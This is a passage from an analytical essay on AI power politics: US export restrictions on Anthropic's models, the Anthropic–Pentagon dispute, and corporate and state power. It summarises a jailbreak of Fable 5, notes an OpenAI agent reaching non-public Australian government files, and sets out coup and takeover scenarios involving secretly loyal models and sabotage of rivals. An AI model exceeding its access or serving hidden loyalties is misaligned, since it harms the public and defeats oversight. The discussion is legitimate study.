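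Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to repair their systems before people likely to misuse similar abilities got access to them. All eleven named partners were American. Other countries still gained something, because German users also get the fix when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows. But the partners had little reason to check software that only a German railway uses.

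European institutions had no access in the first weeks. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argued in an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, that Europe had itself to blame. She pointed to the EU's AI Act, which applies once a developer places a model on the European market and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Anthropic might avoid the Act's obligations by keeping Mythos in a closed preview. Ilves also thought that Washington no longer fully trusted its European allies, and that Europe lacked a secure laboratory for testing dangerous models. Britain had one, AISI, and an agreement with the United States to cooperate on tests.

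Her account of Anthropic's motives is an inference, and by June the company was opening the programme to Europeans anyway. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access once they met its security requirements. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), these reportedly included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

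These newcomers had waited eight weeks, about three times as long as the government's later ban. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months of the June announcement. If that forecast is right, the newcomers missed between an eighth and a quarter of the time defenders had to prepare. A private company had imposed this delay without any order from Washington.

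### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

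Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the restrictions was a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 identify software flaws. The government had some reason for concern, because a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would in effect have given anyone with a Fable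 account access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was far from complete. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and said that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws. The company later tested other models on the same tasks, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

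Anthropic was losing sales and had an interest in this conclusion, but many specialists agreed with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They thought the order could help America's adversaries more than hurt them, and argued that other American and Chinese models had the same ability. Some signatories worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, such as Nvidia, a Glasswing partner.

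There are also reasons to take the government's side seriously. Amazon raised the alarm even though it had invested in Anthropic, and the administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously to the warning. Outsiders could not judge whether officials knew of something worse. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reasons for it. Some observers, however, suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of their earlier dispute over military uses of AI.

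### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in the next office, American export law treats this as a "deemed export" to France. Lutnick's letter applied the same principle to AI models. To comply, Anthropic therefore had to know the nationality of each user, because blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough.

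Anthropic had no reliable way to check this in real time. An account might belong to an American bank with programmers from ten countries. Many requests also reach a model through other software, without anyone logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for customers, warned that even an automated tool could break the rule if it passed a foreign employee's request to one of the models.

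Mistakes could lead to criminal penalties, so a fairly good nationality check would not have been enough. If a service had 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, a check that identified 99% of the foreigners would still let in 500,000 people without a licence. Switching the models off was therefore the only safe way to comply that evening.

The software developer Simon Willison recorded when Fable 5 stopped replying by running a script that sent it a short greeting about once a minute (Willison 2026). He received the last reply at 9:57 pm, a little over four and a half hours after Anthropic had received the letter. About a minute later, he got an error message suggesting an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

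The Commerce Department's authority to do this is doubtful. When someone uses an AI model over the internet, the model stays on the developer's computers and the user receives only its answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order annulled, and on 18 June members of Congress asked the department for the order's legal and factual basis.

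Legal limits like these give a foreign government little protection against a sudden loss of access. Anthropic complied within hours, while a court usually takes weeks or months to rule. A country that relies on American courts to keep its AI running therefore needs a substitute to use until they decide.

### Access returns, with conditions

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in a letter of 26 June, let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 US companies and agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's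 Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for current and future models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often too, so foreign users got back a slightly less convenient product because of negotiations they had no part in.

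The Commerce Department kept the power to require licences again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the letter of 30 June quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter does not define either condition, provides for no notice, hearing or appeal, and gives customers no rights. A German company could do everything its contract required and still lose access because the US government was dissatisfied with Anthropic.

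### What allies could do about it

The European Commission objected two days after the order. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He added that Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

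French politicians were blunter. Bruno Retailleau warned that others could unplug a dependent nation overnight, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association that collected these reactions, rejects the idea that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, but its commentator criticized the order for sorting people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed. It could have let an American cybercriminal keep his access while cutting off a French security researcher.

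The EU soon had to take the matter to the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. Britain tried too, but Downing Street was told there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). This weakens Ilves's argument about Europe, because a trusted testing laboratory and close relations with Washington may have helped Britain get early access but did not help it keep that access.

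The United Arab Emirates asked to be involved in decisions about access controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*) that trusted partners should apply similar standards together, so that nobody had such controls imposed on them. Taking part would give the UAE earlier warning and a chance to object. Requiring the UAE's agreement before the United States could withdraw access would protect it more, but Sharaf did not ask for that.

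Exactly what European institutions lost is unclear. The Next Web reports that NATO and ENISA were cut off, but on 1 July the Commission was still seeking access to Mythos. Anthropic had also said the order did not affect its other models, which seem to include the Mythos Preview that Glasswing members already had. The Commission did have a substitute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Foreign governments had little visible influence on the outcome. Lutnick attributed the end of the controls to Anthropic's promises and his department's new assessment of the risk. President Trump also seems to have softened towards the company after meeting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France.

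Foreign users probably benefited because Americans had lost the models too. American companies wanted Fable 5 back, American security experts organised the open letter, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have excluded only foreigners, and far fewer people with influence in Washington would have had a reason to complain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig was already advising companies to consider whether they needed such checks. If these checks become routine, a future ban on foreign users could last much longer.

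### How much the cut-off hurt

Earlier discussion of trade dependence suggested looking at how much a customer loses while the supply is cut off and how hard it is to switch. Most users of Fable 5 lost little and could switch easily. Suppose a programmer does 10% more work with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8 (an invented figure). The models were unavailable for twelve working days, so she would have lost a little over one day's work. If every American model disappeared for a year and the next best substitute made her 30% slower, she would lose about 75 days' work.

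Switching was easy partly because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few companies could have retrained staff or rebuilt products around it in that time. Those that had used it in their software could usually redirect requests to Opus 4.8, although Greenberg Traurig advised them to check their contracts and data rules first. A hospital system that had depended on one model for five years would find switching much harder, so we can learn little from this case about losing access after dependence has built up slowly.

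Cyber defenders also had to keep up with attackers, but the ban limited the harm by denying foreign criminals legitimate access to Fable 5 too. The US government was in a stronger position. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, to use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A country could therefore lose a defensive tool on the orders of a government that may be using the same tool to attack. Allies have little to fear while relations are good, but they still depend on US goodwill, which is the kind of dependence Pettit's theory describes.

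Chatham House also argues that the ban did little for American security. Restrictions at release do not slow the development of stronger models, and barring foreign safety institutes from testing them leaves everyone with less evidence about the risks. But a government that disagreed with these arguments could still issue another such order.

In June, losing the best model meant using one that was slightly worse. Superintelligence held by a single country would be much harder to replace, and its owner could gain more by withholding it. The speed of the cut-off is still relevant, because a more valuable model on the developer's own computers would be just as easy to switch off. The quick return of access in June is much weaker evidence of how soon access would return, because it depended on pressures that might be absent if the model gave its owner a decisive advantage.

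### Staged releases and two blocs

Restricted releases continued after Fable 5. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to American organisations, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limit but had not issued an order like the one to Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." A foreign customer who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI that week would still not have had access to the newest model.

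The request was in line with a presidential order of 2 June, which invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to partners. The scheme is voluntary and expressly rules out compulsory licences. The law firm Spencer Fane considers it coercive in practice, because companies now know what the Commerce Department can do to those that displease it.

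On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. All three include its most capable models, among them Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing's members move into one of them. Foreign security teams now have a more predictable way to apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

Meanwhile, the United States was asking other countries to join Pax Silica, the group it leads to secure chips, minerals and other supplies for AI. The EU and several European governments joined in late June, while the ban on Fable 5 was still in force. Kazakhstan joined on 25 June. Membership tied these countries more closely to American supply chains but did not exempt their citizens from the ban.

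China offers an alternative. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and that the organization is independent of the United Nations. Kazakhstan signed this agreement as well.

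Its members hope for a say in AI standards. Chinese open-weight models offer more direct protection against another cutoff like the one in June, and a country can use them without joining any group. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model in September, although the kingdom also has a deal with Nvidia for American chips. Japan, a close American ally, is willing to use cheaper Chinese models for less sensitive work, Business Standard reports. A Chinese model that runs only on Chinese computers would be a poorer safeguard, because Beijing could cut it off as easily as Washington cut off Fable 5.

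The United States has started to object to countries joining both Pax Silica and the Chinese body. By late October, the State Department was saying that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for superintelligence, the administration's preferred word for AI. Indonesia wants to work with both sides, and Singapore is considering joining the Chinese body. Kazakhstan may find the choice especially expensive. It has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley", and its officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

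## Could AI companies come to rival or control governments?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two newest models by sending it a letter. So American AI companies currently obey direct orders from their own government. A company with far better AI than anyone else might be harder to command, because a government's power over it depends partly on knowing what the company can do and being able to manage without it.

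### What companies hold and what states hold

Governments paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but private companies lead the development of AI. Segal reports that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. As a result, the companies own the best models and employ most of the people who understand them. They know what an unreleased model can do months before anyone else, and they choose their customers, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

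States have powers that no AI company has, though superior AI could weaken several of them.

| State power | Why it works now | What superior AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Courts can fine a company and imprison its managers | Regulators may not understand a new ability, or may hear of it too late |
| Land and energy | Data centres are large, fixed and hungry for power | Companies could build their own power stations faster, but would still need land |
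| Purchasing | Government contracts bring income and prestige | Other income could make the contracts unimportant |
| Seizure | Officials can take over buildings and computers | Seized computers could become more useful, or much better defended |
| Force | Companies have no armies | A company could design and build its own weapons |

Government powers that depend on information would probably weaken first. A regulator cannot restrict an AI ability it doesn't know about, and Segal warns that governments may be unprepared for sudden breakthroughs. The power to use force would weaken last, since a company would need to turn its AI into weapons, and the factories making them would be hard to hide. Segal thinks companies with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power, but he does not estimate how likely this is.

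Better AI could also weaken the company's position by automating research, which would remove one of its best protections against government seizure. If a government seized a leading developer today, many researchers might leave, and the captured models would soon be out of date. If AI did most of the research, the government would need only the model, the computers and a few people to run them.

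### Could one company outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson earlier estimated that a company with a nine-month monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world. Kokotajlo thinks a company could do this through trade. It would keep its best AI and sell the second best, which would still be far better than anything its competitors offered. It would spend the income on raw materials and labour to build factories and robots that could make more of both.

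The company's customers would grow richer too, and normally they could buy the new technology later. But the company could refuse to sell them anything that would help them catch up. Once its factories could supply themselves, it would no longer need anyone's money, and the money it had paid suppliers would buy little that mattered. Kokotajlo gave a 5% to 50% chance to an extreme version of this, in which superintelligent AI uses thousands of rented laboratories to develop microscopic robots in less than three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%.

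Davidson's main objection is that the leading AI company would need other companies' cooperation. ASML, for example, could reject a poor offer for its chipmaking machines, wait six months and deal with the second-best AI developer instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could steal ASML's data, buy the company or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because companies like ASML keep their secrets on computers with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. Going to the suppliers would take months, and the leader's advantage would last only nine months.

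Suppliers who bargained well and governments that taxed the company would greatly slow its growth. Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of capital, which doubles every month as long as it reinvests all its profits. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If governments took half of the profits each month, its capital would grow by 50% a month and reach only about $38 trillion. If suppliers took half of the gains first and governments then took half of the remainder, its capital would grow by 25% a month and reach about $7.5 trillion.

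Governments would have to impose these taxes quickly, and a parliament that needed a year to pass a new one would be too late. The company could also put its factories in countries that promised to tax it lightly.

Competition between developers is a more immediate obstacle. If two companies have similar AI, customers can play them off against each other, and a company that sells only its second-best model will lose business to a rival that sells its best. But Kokotajlo argued that the leading company might stop others from developing superintelligence for years, perhaps by sabotage, and Davidson considered this his strongest point. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, would then gain nothing by waiting for a second customer.

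Sabotage on that scale would bring the company into conflict with governments, including its own. Most of its computers would be in data centres that the police could enter, and other companies would own many of them. The plan is most plausible if the home government either does not notice it or helps. A company that succeeded with its government's help might still be under that government's control, which would be closer to one country outgrowing the others.

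### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest test of whether a company can refuse its own government began in the autumn of 2025 and involved Anthropic, then an important military supplier. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

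Most of the public record of the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats the main facts as undisputed. Anthropic's terms let the military use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control. The department now wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

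Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the Defense Department move to another supplier. The department held that a vendor should have no veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

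On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable. He then gave them until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable.

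Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. No American company had received the supply chain label before, according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, an analysis from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

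The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The military also kept using Claude to support its operations in the war with Iran.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

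| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| Malicious intent | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Permanent ban on the wider measures | Exclusion from the department's supply chain stands |

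In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's constitutional right to free speech. The government had by then dropped its central claim, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin pointed out that the department had kept negotiating after the designation and had told Anthropic, "we are very close here."

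The appeals judges concluded that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, and saw no link to Anthropic's public statements. They considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also accepted the department's fear that soldiers might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

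The ruling could affect companies that have nothing to do with AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor would count as a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

The case was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request because it has overturned several decisions in favour of the executive since 2018. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain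 Risk* (2026). He said the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

### Can a company refuse its own government?

Anthropic refused, and nine months later it still had both restrictions. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed the figure. It could afford the loss. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on the Nasdaq, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

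Hegseth's first order was far more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of its military contracts. Google and Amazon, its main sources of computing power, both work for the Pentagon. If they had obeyed a ban on all business with Anthropic, the company might have had nowhere to run its models. The formal letter did not go that far, and Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban. The law therefore protected Anthropic more than the quality of its AI did, and that protection lasts only as long as the government obeys the courts.

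The government could also manage without Anthropic. Michael said that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). If Claude had been the only model of its strength, the department would have had to accept Anthropic's terms, do without the model or use the law to take it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government might well use legal force when it has no substitute.

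The administration was not fully united on Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). While the Pentagon was defending its blacklisting of the company in court, other officials were discussing using its Mythos model for sensitive work. An AI company with something valuable to offer can look for allies in one department against another.

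Fried thinks the dispute was about who has authority over a critical military capability, and only superficially about ethics. The terms "autonomous weapon" and "human in the loop" have no precise meaning, so whoever interprets them in a crisis has real power. If every supplier had its own rules, a single operation could comply with one contract and violate another. Fried adds that a supplier that could suspend service would have something close to a veto over the state.

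This last concern doesn't fit the case well. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop that use, so it could only complain that the government had broken a contract. The concern would be stronger for a model that ran on the developer's own computers, or one that needed constant updates to keep up with an enemy's AI.

Supporters of the Pentagon accept that a company may turn down government work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on that vendor. But Amodei had offered to leave, and Lin said the department was free to accept and buy from someone else. She ruled only the additional punishment unlawful.

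It is also unclear how much the Pentagon minded the restrictions themselves. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording may give the government more leeway than Anthropic's did. OpenAI has also been more deferential in public, writing that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

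### Companies and smaller states

A foreign government has fewer ways to put pressure on an American developer. An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal, and the Australian parliament took up the case at a hearing in October 2026. A government in this position may be able to tell from its own logs that somebody opened the files. But the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do and what happened to the information is usually in the developer's records, which are stored in another country.

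Australia can prosecute OpenAI, fine its local business, stop buying its products or ban them. Each of these would also hurt Australian users, and Australia accounts for a small part of OpenAI's sales. To get evidence from the company's American managers, Australia would need their cooperation or the US government's. Australia depends most on OpenAI's goodwill before the government knows an incident has happened, because it cannot yet ask for help.

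California, which has more people than Australia, has much more power than Australia over OpenAI because the company is based there. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the company's testing practices, Broadband Breakfast reports, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. The judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and witnesses without asking another government.

### Voluntary promises and binding laws

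In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which contains promises about internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. State laws are narrower but binding. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

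A million dollars is very little to a company that has just raised $81.3 billion. The duty to report incidents may matter more, because it gives officials information that only the developer has. In a letter to California's governor in October, OpenAI supported stronger rules, including requirements for annual independent audits and effective ways to shut a system down.

A voluntary promise can still constrain a company when the government has other ways to punish it. After the events of February and June, a developer would think carefully before breaking a promise to the White House. But officials could overlook a broken promise by a company they liked and react harshly to a smaller lapse by a critic. A law with published duties and a right of appeal gives the public some protection from companies, and it also makes companies less vulnerable to arbitrary treatment by officials.

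### Absorbed, partnered or independent

If AI becomes much more powerful, states might absorb the companies that build it. China is already closer to this than the United States. Its technology companies and government do not always want the same things, but Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, and he counts the stable relationship between companies and government among China's advantages.

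If a government absorbed an AI company, the company could not rule on its own account, but it also could no longer refuse the government as Anthropic did. A government that wanted to watch all its citizens would not have to persuade a supplier, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power inside the state. Foreign customers would deal directly with the government instead of with a company that sometimes resists it.

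Segal would prefer a partnership with strong ties between the government and the companies and rules that support innovation. He warns that overstepping or politicising the relationship could slow American progress and make foreign partners distrust American AI. OpenAI is an example of such a partnership. It supports federal testing of advanced models, and Caroline Zier, who leads its strategic national security work, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense.

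People who move between governments and AI companies help each side understand the other, but it can become unclear whose interests they serve. A government could lose control to a company it works with, without open conflict. If it relied on one company to explain the technology, design the tests and supply the AI that checked the results, it would keep all its legal powers but have little idea when to use them. Several competing suppliers and a well-staffed public testing institute would make this less likely.

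Companies could also become independent powers. Segal cites the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who thinks technology companies already exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. Fried thinks companies claim to speak for humanity but are increasingly at the mercy of particular governments. Events in 2026 support Fried's view of American companies' relationship with Washington, while Bremmer's description better fits their relations with small countries.

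Fried finds in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, published in May 2026, the argument that being able to build the technology would not give a company a right to govern with it. At the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah said that developers could not set the ethical limits of their systems by themselves, because competition and money influence them.

The English East India Company is the best-known case of a company that ruled territory. It won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of more than 200,000 men. It conquered Indian rulers but remained subject to the British state. When it ran short of money in 1772, it had to ask the government for a loan, and Parliament used the opportunity to start regulating it. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown.

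Parliament could do this because the company's directors lived in London, its charter came from the state and its trade depended on British ports and the Royal Navy. AI companies similarly depend on the United States for data centres, electricity and protection from foreign attack. A company would have to replace all three before it could ignore the US government, but it could gain great power over a smaller country much earlier.

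## What happens to groups whose power rests on being needed?

The English East India Company obeyed Parliament because it needed British ports and the Royal Navy. Governments and employers similarly need people. A general needs soldiers who will follow orders, a treasury needs taxpayers, and a factory owner needs staff who turn up. If enough of these people can refuse, rulers and owners often have to offer them something, such as higher wages or the vote. If AI could fight, administer and produce as well as people do, rulers and owners would lose little by rejecting such demands.

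In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike. After three days, their employers offered a raise of about 62% over six years, and the final contract ruled out fully automated port equipment. If machines had already been unloading the ships, the strike would have cost the employers very little.

Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate. Slave owners depended on their slaves' work and gave them almost nothing for it. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, labour became scarce everywhere. In England wages rose and serfdom faded, even though Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later responded to scarce labour by binding peasants to the land. AI could weaken people's position by doing their work, which would make them less needed, and by helping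 a government watch and police them, which would make it harder for them to refuse.

### Whom does a ruler have to please?

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) sets out selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. It may be about half of the voters in a democracy and a few thousand officers and officials in a dictatorship.

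In a simple version of the theory, a challenger promises to share the state's whole revenue, R, equally among a new coalition of the same size. Each of the leader's supporters has a W/S chance of a place in that coalition, where they would receive R/W. Changing sides is therefore worth (W/S) × (R/W) = R/S to each supporter. The leader must pay each of them slightly more than that and can keep the rest of the revenue, about R × (1 − W/S). The table applies this to three invented states, each with revenue of $100 billion.

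| Selectorate | Winning coalition | Payment to each supporter | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5 million | $10,000 | $50 billion |
| 10 million | 10,000 | $10,000 | $99.9 billion |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | $5 million | $50 billion |

The leader in the first row may find it cheaper to build schools and roads that benefit everyone than to pay five million people separately. The leader in the second row doesn't have this reason to build them, and supporters accept little because the leader could replace them from a pool of ten million.

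AI could move a country from the first row to the second if its ruler came to need far fewer soldiers, officials and voters. It could also move a country to the third row if only a few thousand engineers could run the government's AI. Those engineers would be hard to replace and could demand a great deal, at least until the AI could maintain itself.

Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) found that much of the statistical support for the theory disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. Jessica Weeks (2014) objected that generals and party leaders often have power of their own, which they would keep if the ruler fell. The theory is still useful for asking which groups a government could safely ignore.

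An oil economy is the closest existing equivalent to one that runs on AI, because its income hardly depends on most citizens' work. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. According to the theory of the resource curse, countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and be less democratic, partly because their rulers have little reason to develop a population they don't need to tax. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) mentions the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has mineral deposits worth an estimated $24 trillion. Almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, though decades of war and authoritarian rule also help to explain their poverty.

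### A small group seizes power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, is about people who use AI to take control of a state. Plotters have always needed accomplices, and some accomplices refuse. In August 1991, coup leaders in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was organising resistance. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

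Suppose each person who takes part in a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. With 20 people and many obedient AI systems, it is about 82%.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI openly loyal to him or her personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve one person, and those models could pass the loyalty on when they helped build their successors. Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

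A coup of this kind would require AI that has either replaced a large part of the armed forces or become good enough to defeat them. It could happen before AI has taken over the economy. Armies still consist mainly of people, so the first condition is far from met. The second is harder to meet if several companies and agencies have AI of similar strength, because the coup's opponents can use it too.

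### Governments stop investing in their citizens

Drago and Laine describe how ordinary people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In their view, governments and companies look after people because they bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the position of those in charge by voting, leaving or rebelling. AI that replaced most workers would remove the first reason and might weaken the second by strengthening surveillance and policing.

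Suppose a government spends $150,000 to educate a child, who then pays $300,000 more in tax over a lifetime. The treasury gains $150,000. If AI does most skilled work and the extra tax falls to $30,000, the treasury loses $120,000. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to pay them.

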